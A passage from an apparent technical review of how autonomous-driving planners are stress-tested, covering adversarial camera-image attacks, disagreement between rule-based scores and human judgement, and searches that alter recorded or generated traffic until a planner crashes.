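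The high figures may also not carry over to real accidents. The test clips came from the same generator and procedure as the training clips, so the evaluator may have learned features of Wan 2.7's accidents that real ones lack. Requiring equal risk before the incident guards against treating all generated footage as dangerous, but it does not rule out subtler shortcuts, such as relying on distortions that appear only when the generator produces a crash. Testing the evaluator on real accident footage, like the dashcam clips in the survivorship study, would be much more informative.

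Even a perfect AUC here would not rule out misranking, because the measure compares futures that often come from different scenes, whereas a planner has to rank candidates within one scene. Ang and colleagues' test on pairs of good and bad candidates is closer to that task. RISE's planner generates six candidates and picks the one with the highest confidence, which it learned from closeness to the human's path. The risk estimate affects this choice only indirectly, by adjusting the predicted future that the planner receives.

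This may help explain why driving scores changed so little. Adding CounterDrive to the full system raised its PDM score from 91.2 to 91.5 out of 100, and adding it to a version without the step-by-step decisions raised the score from 89.7 to 90.5. Another likely reason is that NAVSIM contains few scenes in which recognising an accident would change the result.

### Altered camera images

Another way to test a ranking is to see how easily an attacker can overturn it. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attack called DERAIL, which alters the front camera's image but leaves the traffic unchanged. The attacker, assumed to have full access to the planner's network, makes changes that are hard to see and chosen to push the planner towards dangerous driving.

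They attacked four planners on NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive adjusts 20 standard trajectories to the scene and scores them. The other three, from the GTRS family, score much larger sets of stored trajectories. None had a separate safety check between the scorer and the vehicle. The percentages below are the shares of scenes in which the chosen trajectory caused a collision with recorded traffic.

| Planner | Candidates | Collisions, original image | Collisions, altered image |
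|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% |

Departures from the drivable area also rose, from 0.4% to 47.9% for GTRS-Aug, for instance.

These are collision counts, but for two planners they also show the minimum share of scenes in which the ranking changed. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense choose from fixed lists, so the trajectory they chose with the original image was still available after the image changed. The planner therefore switched from a trajectory that avoided a collision to one that caused it in at least 35% of scenes for GTRS-Aug and 18% for GTRS-Dense. The argument is less exact for DiffusionDrive, because changing the image also changes its candidate trajectories slightly.

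Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on every planner, but they count any drop in the PDM score as a success, however small. An attack can therefore succeed without causing a crash, so the collision rates are a better measure of danger.

Bouzidi and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, in which they digitally pasted a coloured patch onto the image of a nearby vehicle to imitate a printed poster. The patch has to work from many distances and angles, whereas the first attack could tailor its changes to each frame. As a control, they pasted on patches with random textures.

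| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Random patches changed the collision rate by less than one percentage point for every planner, so merely covering part of a vehicle does not explain the effect. Random patches still met the looser success measure in 42% to 55% of cases. Even the designed patches had a small effect on GTRS-DP. The figures probably overstate the patches' effect, because Bouzidi and colleagues tested each patch on the same drive they had used to design it. They did not print any patches or drive past them.

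#### Why small margins matter

Suppose the safe candidate leads a dangerous one by a margin m, and a change to the image can raise or lower any score by at most Δ. In the worst case the safe candidate falls by Δ and the dangerous one rises by Δ, so the order can reverse only if

2Δ > m.

In the invented braking example from the first section, the two predicted scores differed by about 0.003. If braking had been ahead by that amount, moving the scores toward each other by just over 0.0015 each would have made the car drive on.

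Bouzidi and colleagues present a version of this inequality as sufficient for a switch, but their proof covers only the worst case. A change to the image may raise both scores and leave their order intact. The inequality does guarantee that no permitted change can reverse the pair's order if 2Δ is smaller than m. A planner with wide margins would therefore be harder to attack, and probably also less sensitive to ordinary errors in its scores.

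They argue that margins are small in practice, especially in large candidate sets, where some dangerous trajectory is likely to score almost as well as the safe one. Their main evidence, that the attacks work, is indirect. The comparison between planners also doesn't fit the argument about set size very well, since GTRS-Dense has the most candidates and had the lowest collision rate under attack. Measuring the margins in each scene would help settle how much they explain.

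### Misranking or corrupted perception?

Under attack, a scorer rates a candidate trajectory that collides above one that would have avoided the collision. This ranking is wrong in terms of outcomes, but the error may have started in perception, because the attack also changes the scene representation the scorer uses.

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested an attack that tried to distort the scene representation as much as possible, without aiming for any particular driving behaviour. It left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%. For the GTRS planners, the rate rose from 11.3% to 16.0% in one case and from 9.5% to 11.2% in another, and fell from 7.9% to 5.7% in the third. General damage to perception therefore causes far fewer collisions than damage aimed at the choice of trajectory. It can still cause other failures, such as leaving the drivable area, which GTRS-Aug did in 17.0% of scenes.

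In a separate comparison, altering only the left camera raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 41.2%. The attack evidently doesn't need to erase the car ahead from the front camera's image. But the planner joins its camera images into one panorama before processing them, so a change on the left may still affect how the network represents the road ahead.

Neither result completely separates the two explanations. Planners such as DiffusionDrive, which learn to detect other road users as well as to plan, allow a more direct test, in which a tester runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector still finds the car ahead in the right place but the scorer ranks hitting it above avoiding it, the ranking is probably at fault. If the detector misses the car, the error began in perception.

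DERAIL is weak evidence about rare traffic. It shows that a deliberate attacker can cause dangerous rankings, and the random patches show that arbitrary changes seldom do. An unusual cut-in differs from both because it changes the true danger of each candidate trajectory as well as the image. A scorer could therefore resist every altered image and still misrank the trajectories in a cut-in.

### Who supplies the true order?

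All these tests need a correct answer for comparison. The answers came from the PDM score in the 200-scene test, from a safety operator in the dummy trials, and partly from annotators in CounterDrive. A rule-based score is easy to compute and consistent, but people do not always agree with it.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) first scored the human drivers in NAVSIM with the extended PDM score from NAVSIM v2. If the score matched expert judgement, these drivers should have come close to full marks, but they averaged 0.90 on the test scenes. Their sub-scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision all rounded to 1.00, while progress and lane keeping averaged 0.87 each. The lane-keeping rule gives zero to a vehicle that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped van.

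Song and colleagues then collected pairs of trajectories on which the rules and human judgement were likely to differ. Each pair consisted of the human driver's trajectory and a stored alternative. In 663 test pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the remaining 503, the alternative made more progress than the human driver. One of the researchers labelled the preferred trajectory in every pair.

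The extended PDM score agreed with those labels in 41.4% of pairs. The selection favoured pairs that the score was likely to get wrong, so this figure does not show that it is wrong more often than right in general. In the progress-only pairs, it had to rank the faster alternative higher because both trajectories had perfect marks for everything else. The labeller preferred the human's slower trajectory in 304 of those 503 pairs.

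Song and colleagues also trained DriveCritic, a vision-language model that takes in both images and text, to judge the pairs. It agreed with the labels in 76.0% of cases, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without extra training. The labeller chose the recorded human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so a model that could identify the human trajectory and always chose it would score 78.2%, slightly more than DriveCritic. Some of DriveCritic's success may therefore come from spotting human-looking trajectories rather than assessing the scene. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, DriveCritic chose the same trajectory in only 81.8% of pairs.

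A single labeller's judgements can't show how often two experts would have agreed. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of human judgements in *DriveJudge*. They searched recorded driving for moments when the human driver scored badly under the rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators judged 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second samples to be failures.

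On a test set of 1,083 samples, the extended PDM score separated reasonable from unreasonable driving with an AUC of 0.577, only slightly better than chance, though the samples were again selected in a way that made the task hard for it. Sun and colleagues' own system, DriveJudge, reached 0.789. It uses a vision-language model to decide which rules matter in the scene and ordinary code to apply them. For a car edging around an obstacle, it might ignore lane keeping but still check the distance to other vehicles. Applying the rules in code keeps them precise, but the vision-language model can introduce a new kind of error by switching off a rule that matters.

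These disagreements are only limited evidence about whether scorers prefer dangerous trajectories, because neither trajectory in the DriveCritic pairs collided or left the drivable area according to the rules. The dispute was about whether to cross a lane line or how quickly to proceed. A scorer can disagree with the PDM score on such a pair without preferring danger, and one that agrees with it may still have preferred a trajectory that an experienced driver would reject. When one candidate hits another vehicle and the other does not, the rule's answer is much harder to dispute, at least for the recorded future. Testers can therefore rely on rules for pairs like those in the 200-scene test, but they need human judgement for near misses and for risks that develop after the four-second window.

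Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset includes human ratings of several trajectories in the same long-tail scene. According to Song and colleagues, experts supply three reference trajectories with different ratings, and a planner's Rater Feedback Score is based on the reference closest to its own trajectory. The ratings order trajectories within a scene, as a test of ranking requires, and allow for more than one acceptable way to drive. However, they are expensive to collect, and without a published rubric it is unclear what separates a 7 from an 8.

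Scoring by distance also works poorly near a collision. Two trajectories can be equally close to a highly rated reference even though one clips a parked car. Rao and colleagues' stopping scene showed that a shift of a few centimetres can make a good trajectory fail. A human rating of a nearby trajectory would hardly reflect a difference that small, so a test that uses such ratings still needs a separate collision check.

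## Altering recorded traffic until a planner fails

Testers often create a dangerous scene by altering an ordinary recorded one. A program changes the motion of one or more road users, runs the planner in the altered scene and measures how close the ego vehicle comes to a crash. It uses the result to choose the next change, and repeats the process until the ego vehicle crashes or the program reaches its computing limit. The recording supplies a real road and a believable starting situation, and limits on steering and acceleration rule out motions that no car could perform.

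Much of the later work follows three methods from 2021 and 2022: AdvSim, KING and STRIVE. All three measured collisions. Some of the planners they attacked chose trajectories using a learned cost, but none of the studies reports whether the planner had ranked a dangerous candidate above a safe one.

### AdvSim: moving vehicles and editing the laser scan

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) started from six-second scenes recorded in several North American cities. They selected 409 test scenes in which many of the trajectories open to the ego vehicle would have hit other traffic.

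In most experiments, the researchers changed the motion of one nearby vehicle. They generated 200,000 trajectories for it by varying its starting state, and then its acceleration and curvature at each time step. Acceleration had to stay within 2 m/s² along the road and 3 m/s² sideways. They excluded from the search any trajectory that left the road, hit another road user, or hit the ego vehicle as the human had driven it in the recording.

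The planners work from laser-scanner data, so AdvSim also has to edit the scans. It erases the points reflected by the vehicle it is moving, fills in the background behind them, adds the vehicle at its new position and erases the points it now hides. The test therefore covers perception and prediction as well as planning. In one example, the self-driving car hits a crossing pedestrian after the search changes how a nearby bus moves.

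The main experiments used Bayesian optimisation to maximise the sum of a collision cost and the distance between the planner's trajectory and the human's. This method builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. It needed only 75 trials per scene. Each trial was open loop, meaning the planner received one second of data and produced a five-second trajectory without replanning.

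Two of the four planners use a learned cost to choose among sampled trajectories. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced NMP, which learns a cost for every position and moment over the next few seconds and adds up the costs along each candidate. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) introduced P3, which predicts where other road users will be and learns how heavily to penalise a candidate for entering those areas. Both choose the candidate with the lowest cost, and both are trained to give the human driver's trajectory the lowest cost. A third planner, PLT, learns how to combine hand-designed costs. The fourth, IL, imitates human drivers and outputs a single trajectory, so it does not rank candidates.

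| Planner | Chooses by a learned cost? | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | No | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | Yes | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | Yes, built from hand-designed costs | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | Yes | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The collision rates of the three planners with learned costs rose by 20 to 28 percentage points, compared with 5 for IL. This increase can't all be attributed to the cost functions, because the altered scenes also made perception harder. The average precision of NMP's vehicle detector, for example, fell from 81.7% to 72.7%. The evidence against the cost function is stronger for P3, whose score for detecting occupied space fell only from 64.9% to 63.2% while its collision rate nearly quadrupled. Perception errors could still be responsible, though, because that score covers the whole scene and missing a single vehicle can cause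 a crash.

Every crash that AdvSim found had a collision-free alternative: the human's recorded trajectory, which the altered vehicle never touches. If that trajectory was among the candidates, a planner that chose a colliding one ranked the two wrongly, either because of its cost function or because it misperceived the scene. NMP and P3 can assign a cost to any trajectory, so comparing the two costs would have been easy. Wang and colleagues do not report those costs, or whether the candidates included anything close to the recorded trajectory.

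One of their comparisons came close to a search for misranking. They replaced the usual objective with P3's training loss, which grows when the cost function gives other trajectories a lower cost than the human's. Maximising this loss is much like maximising the margin C(b, s) − C(a, s), with the human's trajectory as the safe option b. The search caused collisions in 18.3% of scenes, compared with 32.0% for the usual objective. This lower rate doesn't show that misranking is uncommon, because the loss also grows when the cost function prefers a harmless alternative, and much of the search may have gone towards such cases.

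The failures were largely specific to the planner under attack. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes built against it, compared with 6.8% to 14.0% of those built against the other three planners. Retraining P3 on AdvSim scenes lowered the 32.0% rate to 17.7%, although retraining on difficult recorded scenes alone lowered it to 21.1%.

### KING: following gradients through a vehicle model

AdvSim uses only one number from each trial. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how each adversary should change its steering and acceleration to get closer to the ego vehicle. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and computes its next position from its current speed, steering and acceleration. The model is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect of an early steering movement on the distance between the vehicles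 several seconds later.

KING starts from scenes in the driving simulator CARLA rather than from recordings. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that other vehicles in CARLA typically follow simple rules or replayed trajectories. Hanselmann and colleagues used 80 routes, each with one, two or four adversaries and up to 20 seconds of driving. The objective was the distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary, plus penalties for adversaries that hit each other or left the road.

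An adversary's steering affects this distance by moving the adversary and by changing what the planner sees and how it responds. KING simulates the planner's response in closed loop but leaves it out of the gradient. This saves computation and makes it possible to attack planners whose simulated cameras are not differentiable. With three minutes of computing per route, KING caused a valid collision in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 79.2% when using the full gradient and 68.3% for the best method without gradients.

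Hanselmann and colleagues attacked two planners: AIM-BEV, which receives a correct overhead map of the scene, and TransFuser, which uses a camera and a laser scanner. Both output four future positions directly, without candidates or a learned cost, so the results don't show how a learned cost ranks trajectories.

Much of a retrained planner's improvement on held-out KING scenes may be accidental. Before retraining, AIM-BEV crashed in all of these scenes, since the search had built them to make it crash. Further training on ordinary driving alone cut its collision rate there to 57.1%, and adding KING scenes to the training cut it to 28.6%. Hanselmann and colleagues explain that the adversaries repeat a fixed motion once the search has finished, so a planner with a slightly different driving style can avoid a crash without having become better at avoiding collisions. Hand-written CARLA scenarios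 gave a fairer comparison. The collision rate there fell from 17.5% to 8.1% with KING scenes in the training, but rose to 19.5% with ordinary driving alone.

### STRIVE: searching a learned traffic prior

To get adversaries that behave more like real traffic, Rempe, Philion and colleagues search among the behaviours that a traffic prior can generate. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) describes their method, STRIVE.

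The prior is a neural network trained on cars and trucks in the nuScenes recordings. It represents each vehicle's next six seconds of driving as a list of 32 numbers, called a latent vector. A decoder turns the vectors of all the vehicles into accelerations, which a bicycle model converts into trajectories. Another part of the network estimates how probable each vector is from the map and the previous two seconds of traffic. Changing a vector slightly produces a different trajectory that is usually still realistic.

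Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 recorded clips and removed those in which no other vehicle was likely to reach the ego vehicle, leaving 496 for the rule-based planner described below. For each clip, STRIVE first finds the vectors that reproduce the recorded traffic, including one for the ego vehicle that stands in for the planner.

The search then runs for 200 rounds. In each one, the decoder produces the traffic, the real planner drives through it, and the program adjusts the stand-in to match what the planner did. Gradients pass through the stand-in, so the planner itself can remain a black box. The other vehicles' vectors change so as to reduce their distance to the ego vehicle, with each vehicle i at each time t weighted by

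δᵢₜ = exp(−dᵢₜ) / Σ exp(−d),

where dᵢₜ is the distance and the sum runs over all vehicles and times. The closest encounter gets most of the weight, so nobody has to choose the adversary in advance. Vehicles behind the ego vehicle get a weight of zero, to stop the search from simply ramming it. Further penalties discourage improbable vectors, large departures from the recording, driving off the road and collisions among the other vehicles.

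STRIVE barely penalises the likely adversary for improbable behaviour. It multiplies each car's improbability penalty by a factor that falls from 1, for a car with no δ weight, to 0.005, for a car with all of it. If one car is 2 m from the ego vehicle and another is 6 m away, and all other moments are ignored, their δ weights are 0.982 and 0.018. The factors are then about 0.02 and 0.98, so the nearer car, which is the likely adversary, is penalised about a fortieth as much for the same improbable behaviour. Rempe and colleagues chose this design because the prior's training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it difficult to cause one.

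STRIVE attacked two planners, neither of which had a learned cost. Replay repeats the human's recorded drive and cannot react to anything. The other planner is rule-based. It proposes candidates along its lane, estimates each one's probability of collision, rejects those above a threshold and picks the one that travels furthest. It ranks candidates by a hand-written rule, and the study does not check the ranking. STRIVE made Replay collide in 43.7% of scenes. It made the rule-based planner collide in 27.4%, compared with 1.2% in the unaltered scenes. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) later caused more failures than a variant of STRIVE, but again in rule-based planners.

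#### Looking for a solution

After each crash, STRIVE holds the other vehicles to their adversarial trajectories and searches for an ego vector that avoids the collision and is still probable under the prior. It follows the ego vehicle for eight seconds instead of six to rule out trajectories that only postpone the crash. STRIVE found a solution for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes, roughly 118 of 136, and discarded the rest.

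The solution search has access to the whole future, including an attack that has not yet begun. In one scene, its solution keeps the car out of the roundabout where the collision would have happened, although the planner had no basis for predicting one.

The search also misses some solutions, so the test rejects some solvable scenes. Rempe and colleagues ran the rule-based planner with many different settings, such as higher speed limits or stricter collision thresholds. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenes where the search had found a solution, compared with 11.8% in scenes where it had not. The test does still separate easier scenes from harder ones.

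#### From crashes to a better planner

Rempe and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the crashes into ten groups by the adversary's direction and heading at impact, as seen from the ego vehicle. They named the groups after looking at examples. Head-on crashes were the most common. Crashes from behind most often had no solution, which makes sense if the driver behind was at fault. In some of these, an adversary braked in front of the ego vehicle, which then braked and was hit by a third car.

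The groups revealed a design fault in the rule-based planner, which could not leave its lane. In most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind, it therefore collided whatever its settings. Changing how it ranked candidate trajectories would not have helped, because none of them left the lane.

For the remaining scenes, Rempe and colleagues searched 432 combinations of settings for the one with the fewest collisions. They tested the results on held-out scenes, excluding adversarial scenes in which the planner crashed with every combination.

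| Rule-based planner | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Tuned on ordinary and adversarial scenes together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for danger, switched on by a network | 4.6% | 54.3% |

A single compromise setting made ordinary driving worse, while the switch left the ordinary collision rate unchanged. The planner still crashed in more than half of the adversarial scenes. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 24, 18 and 19 crashes in 35 scenes (or a multiple of these numbers), so the last two rows may differ by a single crash. The settings affected both which candidates were available and how the planner chose among them, so the improvement can't be attributed to better ranking.

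### Do the adversaries drive like people?

A common objection to all these methods is that their adversaries behave in ways no driver would. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) names KING among the methods that put difficulty before plausible behaviour, and proposes human-like pedestrians instead. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows examples in which two later methods, CAT and SEAL, send vehicles off the map. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), searching only for crashes can produce unrealistic behaviour, but strict realism requirements can make the search less effective at finding crashes.

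AdvSim limits the size and type of the change. Its gentle limits on acceleration ensure that a car could make the movement, but a driver might still be unlikely to make it. For example, a car can roll to a stop in the middle of a junction for no reason and still satisfy every limit. KING found a crash of this sort, in which TransFuser failed to slow down for a vehicle that had stopped inside an intersection. Hanselmann and colleagues accept that not all their scenes are likely in daily traffic, because they were looking for rare ones. That is a fair defence of using KING to find weaknesses, but it doesn't establish whether a given weakness matters on the road.

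A vehicle model alone prevents a car from sliding sideways but doesn't limit how suddenly it accelerates. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran STRIVE against a different planner and found that STRIVE's adversaries exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration in 36.4% of time steps. The original STRIVE study reported average adversary accelerations of only about 1 m/s², but an average can hide brief jolts.

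STRIVE penalises adversary motion that is improbable under its traffic prior. It compared this method with a simpler search, similar to AdvSim's, that changed one vehicle's accelerations without a traffic prior. In 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash with Replay, STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). They were also far more probable under the prior, but this is weak evidence of plausibility because STRIVE had optimised for that probability.

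Applying the full penalty to the adversary was less of an obstacle to causing crashes than the method's designers had feared. A variant without the discount still caused crashes in 30.5% of scenes, slightly more than the full method, and its adversaries were much more probable under the prior. This variant also dropped the penalty for departing from the recording, which may have made crashes easier to cause. The share of crashes with a solution fell from 86.8% to 76.1%, so more ordinary behaviour by the adversary evidently does not guarantee a fairer test, although the two sets contained different scenes.

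Even with the full penalty, a scenario's probability under the prior can differ from its frequency on the road. The prior was trained on a limited set of recordings, so its estimates for rare behaviour are unreliable. For example, STRIVE has difficulty making a parked car pull out because parked cars rarely did so in the training data. The penalty can therefore suppress realistic dangers. Adaptive stress testing goes further by including probability in the search objective, but it also depends on the quality of its traffic model.

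### Was the crash avoidable?

An implausible adversary can still be a useful test if the ego vehicle had a safe way to respond. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) separated avoidable from unavoidable crashes before AdvSim appeared. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) offers a finer measure, based on how many safe paths the ego vehicle has, how narrow they are, and how much effort they take to follow.

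A simple rule can stand in for a search. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had either 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance of

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h this comes to about 16 m. The formula allows no time to react, and free space to the side is no use to a car that cannot reach it in time. The study itself describes the result as only "weak evidence" of a weakness that engineers could correct.

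AdvSim guarantees that a collision-free solution exists by keeping the adversary away from the human's recorded trajectory, but this excludes important scenes where the planner must depart from the recording to stay safe. Suppose the human drove on along a clear lane, and the search makes another car cut into the space where the ego vehicle would have been. A human driver would have braked, but AdvSim discards the scene because the recorded trajectory now ends in a collision. AdvSim can therefore find planners that crash when continuing as recorded would have been safe, but it can't find planners that wrongly continue, as in the earlier cut-in example, where a scorer trained on safe driving undervalues braking.

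KING and STRIVE can keep such scenes because they look for a new solution after the crash. KING uses a rule-based expert driver with access to information that the planner lacks, and the expert failed in only about 20% of scenes. Like STRIVE's search, the expert's successes show that a driver who knew more than the planner could have avoided the crash.

Xiao and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a crash against the planner only if a model of a careful and competent driver avoided it. They took the model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and substituted it for the planner while leaving the adversary's trajectory unchanged. The model driver avoided 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes, compared with the 86.8% for which Rempe and colleagues had found a solution. Two other driver models gave similar figures, 5.8% and 6.1%.

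The methods differ enough to explain much of this gap. The model driver reacts with a delay, has no information about the future and can only brake along the ego vehicle's original path. STRIVE's solution can include steering and is computed with the future known. Xiao and colleagues therefore count some crashes as unavoidable that a driver could have steered around, and Rempe and colleagues count some as solvable that no driver would have foreseen. CARS, Xiao and colleagues' method, rewards an adversary for creating conflicts that build up gradually. Restricting the model driver to braking matters most where traffic crosses or merges. It avoided 88.7% of the crashes CARS generated in city traffic but only 57.5% of those at roundabouts.

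None of these tests takes its solution from the planner's own candidates. An expert driver or a traffic prior may avoid a crash with a trajectory that the planner never proposed. For example, STRIVE's rule-based planner could not leave its lane to avoid an oncoming car. Only simulating the rejected candidates, as described earlier, would show which avoidable crashes happened because the planner ranked a dangerous trajectory above a safe one.

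## Scenarios produced by learned generators

STRIVE used a traffic prior to keep its altered traffic close to real driving. More recent methods generate the other vehicles' movements with a learned model and steer it towards danger during generation. Like the planners it is meant to challenge, the model is trained mostly on uneventful driving, so the steering has to produce behaviour that was rare or absent in its training data.

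### Steering a diffusion model

Many of these generators are diffusion models. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To generate traffic, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce trajectories that resemble recorded ones.

Without steering, the model generates each scene with a probability p(scene) that roughly matches the recordings. A tester who wants conflicts defines an energy, a number that is low when two vehicles come into close conflict, and tries to sample in proportion to

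p(scene) × exp(−λ × energy),

where λ sets the strength of the steering, which engineers call guidance. This needs no retraining. At each denoising step, a program estimates the finished trajectory, computes the gradient g of the energy there, and moves the step's mean from the network's proposal μ to

μ − λΣg,

where Σ is the variance of the noise at that step. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses this update with λ folded into the energy.

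This invented example shows the effect of λ. A neighbouring car can take three actions, whose energies are listed below. The other columns give the share of generated scenes in which the car takes each action.

| Behaviour | Energy | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 1 | 99% | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| Cuts in | 0.3 | 1% | 25% | 90% | 11% |
| Swerves into the ego vehicle | 0 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2% | 89% |

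A moderate λ turns a rare but believable cut-in into the usual outcome. A large λ favours the behaviour with the lowest energy, however implausible. If one behaviour's energy is lower than another's by d, it becomes the more common of the two once exp(λd) exceeds the other's original probability divided by its own.

Real samplers only approximate the formula. Early in denoising, a noisy trajectory could still become many different finished ones, and exact guidance would have to account for all of them. Practical methods instead use the gradient at a single estimate of the finished trajectory, which is usually reliable only near the end of denoising.

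### One model as planner and adversary

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of diffusion model as both the planner being tested and the source of its adversaries. The model learned from the nuPlan driving recordings to generate joint trajectories for the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours. The ego vehicle's trajectory serves as its plan, and steering a neighbour's trajectory makes that neighbour an adversary.

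Their energy for a cut-in is the adversary's mean squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane:

E = (1/T) Σ δ(k)²,

where δ(k) is the sideways distance at time step k and T is the number of steps. The energy is lowest when the adversary is already in the lane, and it doesn't mention a collision. The danger comes from the timing, because the guidance switches on only when the two vehicles are a set distance apart. A second energy makes the adversary slow down by penalising it for travelling further than a chosen braking profile allows.

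For junctions, Pal and colleagues use an energy based on the time and distance of closest approach. Aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position tended to produce abrupt or unavoidable collisions, so they aim it at the position the ego vehicle will reach slightly later. Another energy keeps the adversary on the road.

The study ran closed-loop tests on Diffusion Planner, an existing model, and on its own variant of that model. It used 25 hand-picked scenes in which a nearby vehicle was suitably placed, and made that vehicle both cut in and brake.

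| Planner | At-fault collisions, no adversary | At-fault collisions, adversary | nuPlan score, no adversary | nuPlan score, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 4% | 23% | 80.5 | 67.3 |
| New variant | 4% | 26% | 84.7 | 54.0 |

The variant did better in ordinary traffic, but its score fell more under attack. With 25 scenes, each one changes the collision rate by four percentage points, so the collision rates are too coarse to distinguish the two planners, and the variant's larger drop in score is only suggestive. Both planners responded to cut-ins and braking by slowing down and never tried to steer around the adversary.

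These results are collision counts, not ranking errors, because both planners produce a trajectory by denoising instead of scoring a set of candidates. Pal and colleagues did not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided each crash, and they did not report how the results change with guidance strength.

### More crashes, less realism

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, compared six generators, including STRIVE, on the same 100 nuScenes scenes. They attribute jittery motion, abnormal acceleration and off-road driving partly to strong guidance whose errors build up over many denoising steps. Their generator, RiskFlow, produces accelerations and turning rates in a single step, then adjusts them.

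As the number of steered vehicles rose from two to ten, STRIVE's realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14 and RiskFlow's from 0.92 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. STRIVE had the most collisions throughout. This looks like the trade-off in the table above, but the collision figures are hard to interpret because they count scenes in which any two vehicles collided, even if neither was the ego vehicle.

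Without guidance, RiskFlow's base generator produced a collision in 44% to 51% of scenes, depending on how many vehicles were controlled. The full system, which steers towards danger and away from the road edge, produced one in only 39% to 46%. Many of the unguided collisions were probably just the result of poor driving by the generator. Li and colleagues also rescale the collision rates before comparing methods. Their figures imply that the scale from 0 to 1 covers rates of only about 34% to 56%. With three controlled vehicles, the unguided generator's 50% would have put it ahead of every method in the comparison, including STRIVE. A high score on this scale is therefore poor evidence that a generator endangers the planner.

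An experiment in *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off more clearly. SaFeR generates traffic the way a language model generates text. It divides acceleration and turning rate into 63 levels each and treats every pair of levels as a motion token, for a total of 3,969 tokens. A network uses the map and the traffic so far to estimate how likely each token is to come next for a given vehicle.

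The generator normally picks a likely token. To create an adversary, SaFeR instead picks one of the *n* most likely tokens twice a second, choosing one that brings the vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, subject to a feasibility check. Increasing *n* has a similar effect to increasing λ because it allows the search to choose less likely behaviour.

| Tokens allowed (*n*) | Collisions with a replayed ego vehicle | Scenes a reactive planner survives | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
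|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

The divergences measure how far the adversary's speeds and accelerations depart from recorded ones, so lower values are more realistic. Going from 10 to 20 tokens nearly quadrupled the collision rate with little loss of realism. Going from 20 to 50 raised the collision rate by only 3.3 percentage points but tripled the speed divergence. Evidently, the adversary was dangerous and still moved like recorded traffic only within a fairly narrow range of token counts, and Cui and colleagues chose 20.

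Limiting the adversary to 20 tokens at each step does not guarantee a plausible manoeuvre, because half-second motions that each look normal may combine into a sequence that does not. If the adversary picks a token one-tenth as likely as the most likely token ten times in a row, the whole sequence is about ten billion times less likely than one made up of most likely tokens with the same probabilities as those it passed over.

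### Keeping a way out for the ego vehicle

SaFeR's feasibility check estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid the adversary if it drove as well as possible. Formally, the check uses

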